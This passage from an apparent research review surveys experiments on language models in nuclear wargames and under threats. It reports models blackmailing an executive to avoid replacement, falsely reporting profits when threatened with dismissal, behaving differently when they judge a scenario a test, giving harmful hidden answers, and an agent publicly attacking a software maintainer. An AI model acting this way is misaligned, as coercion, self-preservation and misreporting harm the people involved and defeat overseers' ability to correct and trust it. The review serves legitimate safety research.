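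League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, but the contrast with Payne's results is hard to put down to chance. If nuclear use had been 95 per cent likely in their games too, the chance of even two runs without it would be 1 in 400. In the peaceful versions, players set their own goals and wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose moves from a list with many nuclear options. League and Dawson do not know which of these differences mattered. The only change they mention in the version where Red had to win is that goal, so models do not seem to need a list of nuclear options to use nuclear weapons.

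Payne's models also had no explicit goal of gaining territory, but some scenarios came close to giving them one. In the mineral race, whoever held more territory at the end got everything. League and Dawson's explanation therefore fits the rise in GPT-5.2's aggression as well as Payne's does.

### Launch decisions in English and Japanese

If training text shapes these choices, the language a model reasons in should matter, because texts in different languages discuss nuclear weapons differently. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested this on nine models. After nine scripted rounds of a contest between two neighbouring countries, Alpha and Beta, each model advised Alpha in the last round. Alpha had nuclear weapons ready and Beta had none, so a launch would win at once without retaliation.

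The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics, and said that Alpha's leaders expected to win. Touchent ran each combination of model, situation and language 30 times. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of runs in which each launched, first for the English prompt and then for the Japanese one.

| Model | Alpha losing | Sides level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90, 43 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
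| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97, 90 | 93, 17 | 40, 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10, 0 | 33, 0 | 7, 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 53, 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100, 100 | 100, 93 | 100, 97 |

Touchent tested whether the language of the prompt or of the reasoning was responsible by telling Sonnet which language to reason in, using runs where Alpha was already winning. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80 and 7 per cent. The language of the reasoning had the larger effect. Differences in translation cannot explain the fall from 93 to 37 per cent, because the English prompt stayed the same.

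These rates are also sensitive to small changes in instructions. Telling Sonnet to write all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

In English, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral vocabulary, compared with 11 of the 17 where it did not. The model produced its reasoning and its decision together, so the words may not have caused the restraint. Touchent suggests that Japanese, which has everyday words for people and things damaged by the atomic bombs, leads models to reason about victims. But no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and when Alpha was winning, French prompts also reduced Sonnet's launches to zero. In French, Sonnet usually objected that the attack was excessive.

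These results support Panda and Reddie's view that training text matters, at least for models that do not launch readily. GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most runs regardless of language. GPT-5.2's behaviour counts against the idea that its safety training creates a stable threshold. In Payne's tournament it never chose to destroy cities, even when facing defeat, but here it launched in every English run, including those it was already winning.

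The games differed in ways that might explain this. Payne's most severe option mentions population centres, and opponents in his game could retaliate. Touchent's prompt describes launching as a winning move in a board game. He chose this wording because several models, particularly Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes.

Nobody threatened the models with nuclear weapons in this study, so it is evidence about how willing they are to attack, not how they respond to threats.

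### Pressure over Greenland

The wording of a scenario can also make models more coercive in crises that don't involve nuclear weapons. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over American attempts to gain control of Greenland. Games lasted five rounds, and models could choose from eight actions. Four counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric and threats to leave an alliance.

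In English, the models escalated in 10.7 per cent of their moves under neutral instructions, 28.6 per cent when the instructions presented an American takeover as a real possibility, and 10.9 per cent when the instructions emphasized international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future. On a broader index that also counted lies and violations of norms, all eight models became more aggressive under the coercive framing, though Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 changed the most.

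Adl and Williams interpret the rise partly as backlash against coercion. But the escalation rate combines all six roles, so the model playing the United States might have applied more pressure, or the models playing Denmark and Greenland might have resisted more strongly. Only stronger resistance would show how models respond to a threat. Separate rates for each role would help distinguish these explanations.

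The overall escalation rate was lower when the model playing Russia was instructed to act as a spoiler (16.1 per cent) than when it was not (22.2 per cent). The researchers had expected these instructions to undermine cooperation and increase escalation. They suggest that an obvious troublemaker may have encouraged the other players to restrain themselves and appeal to institutions.

The study also has a serious data problem, because some games came from a mock program that imitated the format of a model's replies. Adl and Williams could not confirm that any of their 1,043 Danish and Chinese games came from real models, so their comparisons between languages are unusable. Of the 58 games in which they report that the United States won concessions peacefully, 49 were in Danish or Chinese and so may not have come from real models.

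The English results are more reliable but still imperfect. The classifier marked 387 of the 2,572 English games (15 per cent) as mock or uncertain, and the number of observations in the main analysis implies that it includes them. If these games were spread evenly across the different instructions, they could account for at most 15 of the 18 percentage points by which escalation rose. Escalation therefore probably did rise, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

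### Newer models and human opponents

These studies tested some newer models than Payne did. Adl and Williams tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Touchent tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. But none of the newer models in the Greenland and launch studies played Payne's game, so a difference in behaviour could come from either the model or the rules. Companies have also released more capable models since. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control.

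Panda and Reddie object more broadly that wargames exist to study human judgment, so we can learn about models from games between them, but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Payne partly agrees and wants to calibrate such games first.

The objection is weaker when researchers want to learn how an AI would respond to a human adversary, because the model's behaviour is then what they are studying. But the adversary in these simulations is another model. GPT-5.2's restraint weakened its position because Claude and Gemini detected and exploited it. A person might do the same, as the China team at George Mason seems to have done with GPT-4, or might welcome the restraint and settle.

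### Experiments that could separate the causes

Payne has published his code, so other researchers could change one feature of the game at a time. They could run the same scenario with and without a deadline, tell some models to win and others to keep their country safe, and let some models write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. Testing every combination of these three changes would require eight versions of the game. Playing each version 30 times would take 240 games, more than eleven times as many as Payne ran. Researchers could also test a version that doesn't award territory to whichever side escalated more.

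Testing the effects of training would require access to the models themselves. Some developers release models that others can train further. Researchers could compare a model before and after safety training. They could also train one copy on accounts of crises that ended in compromise and another on an equal amount of unrelated text.

If Payne is right about safety training, the earlier version should use nuclear weapons more readily even without a deadline. If Panda and Reddie are right, the copy that learned about compromise should concede more often under the same rules. If League and Dawson are right, every version should become much more aggressive when told to win. More than one of these explanations could be true, and Touchent's results suggest that both language and the game's rules matter.

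Payne's figures lack the comparison needed to measure the effect of threats. Researchers could get it by making two copies of a game at a particular turn, adding a threat to only one, and repeating this many times. They could also vary whether the threatener had carried out its earlier threats, to see whether credibility changes what a model does as well as what it writes about its opponent. Having people write the threats and choose what to do after a refusal would show whether models treat human threateners as they treat each other.

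## Threats addressed to the model itself

In a wargame, a nuclear threat targets the state the model represents. In other experiments, the model itself is threatened with a bad score, dismissal or replacement. As in the threat game, such a threat can work only if the model values something it would lose.

### Threats written into a prompt

The simplest experiments put a threat in the text of a task. In *OI-Bench*, Liou, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from 2025 on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They then added a fifth option, unrelated to the question, with text urging the model to choose it. Some versions included a threat of a zero score for the whole exam, a computer virus or a bomb. Others included an offer of a reward, an appeal to authority or a simple order. The table shows how many correct answers became wrong, averaged over the 12 models.

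| Content of the added option | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Threats | 19.8 per cent |
| Orders, flattery and other instructions | 13.6 per cent |
| Rewards | 12.7 per cent |
| Appeals to authority | 9.2 per cent |

Threats turned 39 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers into wrong ones, but only 5 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The figure for GPT-5 was 20 per cent with threats and 4 per cent with rewards, so GPT-5 was not simply following any instruction it came across.

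Part of the effect probably comes from the orders that accompany the threats. The most disruptive options combined an order to ignore the question with either a penalty or a bonus, and the penalty had a somewhat stronger effect. The added text can also change answers in ways unrelated to obedience. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 80 to 86 per cent when the extra option contained a threat.

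The model also had little to lose by giving in. If an exam has 100 questions and the model expects to get 80 right, it loses one mark by choosing the extra option and 80 by getting a zero score, so giving in makes sense if the chance of the penalty is above 1 in 80. A model that only maximized its score could therefore reasonably comply even if it rated the threat as unlikely to be carried out. The threats were scripted, and nobody carried them out. The model also had no interests to defend against the person making the threat, either its own or a user's. These results show that threatening text can change what a model does, but they are weak evidence about whether it would give up something important under pressure.

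Threats may also work by making a task seem important. *Under Pressure* (2026) reports tests of a very small version of the language model Qwen 3.5. The model passed all the visible tests in 1 of 20 runs with a calm prompt, 9 of 20 with a threatening prompt, and 10 of 20 with a prompt that appealed to a desire for approval. These numbers are rough because the runs covered only four tasks, but they give no sign that threats work better than appeals to approval. The emotional tone of a prompt might matter separately from any penalty. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

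### An AI agent that learns of its replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) had each of 16 models play Alex, an AI agent that reads a fictional company's emails and can send its own. Alex learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle will replace it that afternoon, and that Kyle is having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the replacement.

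Kyle existed only in text the researchers had written. He never demanded anything from Alex, so his plan endangered the model but was not a threat in Schelling's sense. The model made the only such threat, an attempt at compellence with a deadline a few minutes or hours away.

In the main version, the researchers told the model to serve American interests, and the replacement system had different goals. In a second version, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails described the replacement as a better system with the same priorities. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model.

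| Model | Blackmail when the replacement had different goals | Blackmail when it had the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 per cent | 86 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 per cent | 78 per cent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 per cent | 66 per cent |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 per cent | 25 per cent |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 per cent | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 per cent | 1 per cent |
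| GPT-4o | 15 per cent | 0 |

Across all 16 models, the average was 62 per cent in the first version and 33 per cent in the second. When the emails ruled out a replacement and there was no conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. But when the company abandoned the model's assigned goal, every model leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival in at least some runs, even though the researchers had guaranteed the model's position. Claude Opus 4 did so in 57 per cent of runs.

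These rates do not estimate how often an ordinary office agent would blackmail someone. The researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the board could not be contacted and that his likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic acknowledges that placing the affair next to the replacement plan may have encouraged models to use it, much as readers expect a conspicuous detail in a story to matter later.

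The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 500 runs, it called the situation real 21 per cent of the time and a test 65 per cent of the time. It blackmailed Kyle in 55 per cent of the runs it called real and 6.5 per cent of those it called a test. This suggests that tests could understate the danger, although a model's stated belief may not guide its behaviour. Asking the question also seems to have greatly reduced blackmail, which occurred in about 19 per cent of the runs where the model gave an answer, far below the rates in the table.

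### Dismissal as a real threat

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used something closer to a threat in Schelling's sense. They told a model managing a company's accounts that it would lose its position if the company made losses year after year. The model then reported on two profitable years and three loss-making ones. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, each did this five times. None of their 40 reports on profitable years was false, but 31 of the 60 on loss-making years falsely showed a profit.

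The model could not undo losses that had already happened, so the threat left it no honest way to comply. However, the same warning applied in good and bad years, so this comparison cannot show how often a model would have hidden losses without the warning. A version with losses but no threat of dismissal would show this. Lu and colleagues also point to earlier simulations in which models resisted being shut down.

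### Results for newer models

Anthropic reports in *Teaching Claude Why* that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test. Comparable figures for other companies' 2026 models do not seem to be available.

A perfect score on the blackmail test is better evidence of good behavior for some models than for others. *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explains that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but the model still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. The later models' scores are therefore more encouraging, though these models may have learned about the test from the internet.

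Older models can also behave differently when the test changes. Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, ran a simpler version in which the model answered once instead of acting over several steps. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail or other coercion in 2 per cent of runs, GPT-4o never did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 41.5 per cent. Hryszko suggests developers may have changed the models since 2025, but the simpler format could also explain the lower rates.

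In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found other problems in newer models from several companies, including overriding or deceiving the people they worked for in simulated jobs. They also describe a real case in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a software project, to make him accept a contribution he had rejected. The maintainer had not threatened the agent, so this was a case of an AI using coercion rather than responding to it.

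### What the model might be protecting

A model could resist replacement because it values its own survival or because it wants to achieve an assigned goal. Suppose it values avoiding replacement at 10 and avoiding blackmail, which breaks its rules, at 4. It should then blackmail Kyle if this has more than a 40 per cent chance of preventing the replacement. A model that cared only about its goal would lose nothing if the new system pursued that goal just as well, so even certain success would not justify blackmail.

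GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 fit the goal-seeking explanation well, because they almost stopped blackmailing when the replacement shared their priorities. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate hardly fell. It may have valued its own survival, but some models gave other reasons, writing that they could not verify the new system's priorities or that their own shutdown would harm the company. Anthropic suspects a mixture of self-preservation, poor reasoning and suspicion.

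Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, but such statements may not explain the models' actions. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied four other models in the blackmail scenario. The researchers took reasoning that had led to blackmail, removed one sentence, and had the model continue from that point 100 times. When they kept statements about self-preservation from reappearing, the decision barely changed. Sentences about planning the blackmail had more effect. This is evidence against self-preservation as the motive, although a model could still have an unstated drive to survive.

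Lu and colleagues found more direct evidence for a self-preservation drive. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with it, and adjusting that pattern changed how often a model chose to harm others to survive. But the same pattern might be active when a model writes about a character who wants to survive, so the result does not settle whether the wish is the model's or the character's.

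### Stories about AI

Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude Opus 4 and other models of its time were mostly reverting to patterns from their pretraining data. Almost all of the models' safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, and little of it covered acting alone through email or other tools. On this account, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs tend to do in such stories.

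The researchers tested this by training a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Because the stories and documents were used together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop, though stories alone also reduced misbehaviour. In a separate scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. The name Alex may therefore have raised the blackmail rate too, though nobody seems to have tested this.

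In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on nearly the same text, changing only the material about AI. They then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in written dilemmas.

| Training text | Bad choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45 per cent |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 per cent |
| Stories and articles about well-behaved AIs added | 9 per cent |
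| Stories and articles about badly behaved AIs added | 51 per cent |

This is the clearest evidence that reading about AIs changes how a model behaves when it plays one. Although it concerns a different subject, it also supports Panda and Reddie's suggestion that writing about nuclear strategy shapes models' choices in wargames. But on topics that the added texts did not cover, bad examples made no difference, while good examples reduced bad choices from 40 to 6 per cent. The models were also choosing between two written answers, which is much easier than running an email account.

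### Playing a part

A model might also recognize that it is in an exercise and act as the exercise seems to require. Lu and colleagues may have encouraged this in another of their tests, which posed 1,000 dilemmas between the AI's survival and the good of society. They asked each model for one answer to show users and another to keep hidden. GPT-5's chat version chose to cause harm in 0.9 per cent of its public answers and 92.7 per cent of its hidden ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave almost the same answers in both. Lu and colleagues treat the hidden answers as a sign of what the model would really do, but asking for a hidden answer comes close to asking the model to invent a character with something to hide.

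Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle much less often when it called the situation a test. This does not fit the simplest version of the explanation that the model was merely playing along, because it should then have blackmailed him more often. It could, however, have been playing a different role, such as an AI that behaves well when tested.

Hryszko added a few sentences to his prompt saying that the AI had worked with trusted colleagues for 18 months and was not being tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro's coercion rate fell from 41.5 to 19 per cent, although its goal and the available actions stayed the same. Hryszko concludes that training teaches models both to please users and to distrust them, and that a threat shifts this balance towards coercion. Goal-seeking alone can't easily explain his result. But imitation and role-play would predict the same change, because stories about an AI among trusted colleagues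 tend to be gentler.

### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Imitation has the strongest experimental support so far, because researchers have changed the text given to models and found that their behaviour changed. It is compatible with goal-seeking, since a model could learn from stories that AIs pursue their goals ruthlessly and then do the same with some skill.

Researchers could vary whether blackmail can succeed to help distinguish a model pursuing a goal from one following a familiar plot. In one version of the office scenario, Kyle could cancel the replacement, and in another, the emails would make clear that nobody could stop it. A goal-seeking model should give up blackmail in the second version, while a model following a plot might carry on. Researchers could also replace the affair with an equally damaging but dull secret, such as an expenses error that would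 cost Kyle his job. That should make little difference to a goal-seeking model but more to one that is continuing a drama.

Role-play is harder to isolate, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Researchers could keep the facts of the scenario the same and vary how realistic the setting is, for example by replacing a short prompt with working software and months of ordinary emails. If the model was role-playing, its behaviour should change as the signs of a test disappear.

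For the scenario to test coercion, Kyle would also have to demand something. He could tell the model to hide a safety problem from customers or be replaced. Researchers could then vary what the replacement would do, how often Kyle had carried out earlier threats, and how much harm the customers would suffer. A model whose only goal was the one it was assigned should ignore the threat if its replacement would pursue that goal equally well. A model that valued its own survival should give in more often as the threat became more credible. Having a person play Kyle would show whether the model also resists someone who can change the demand.
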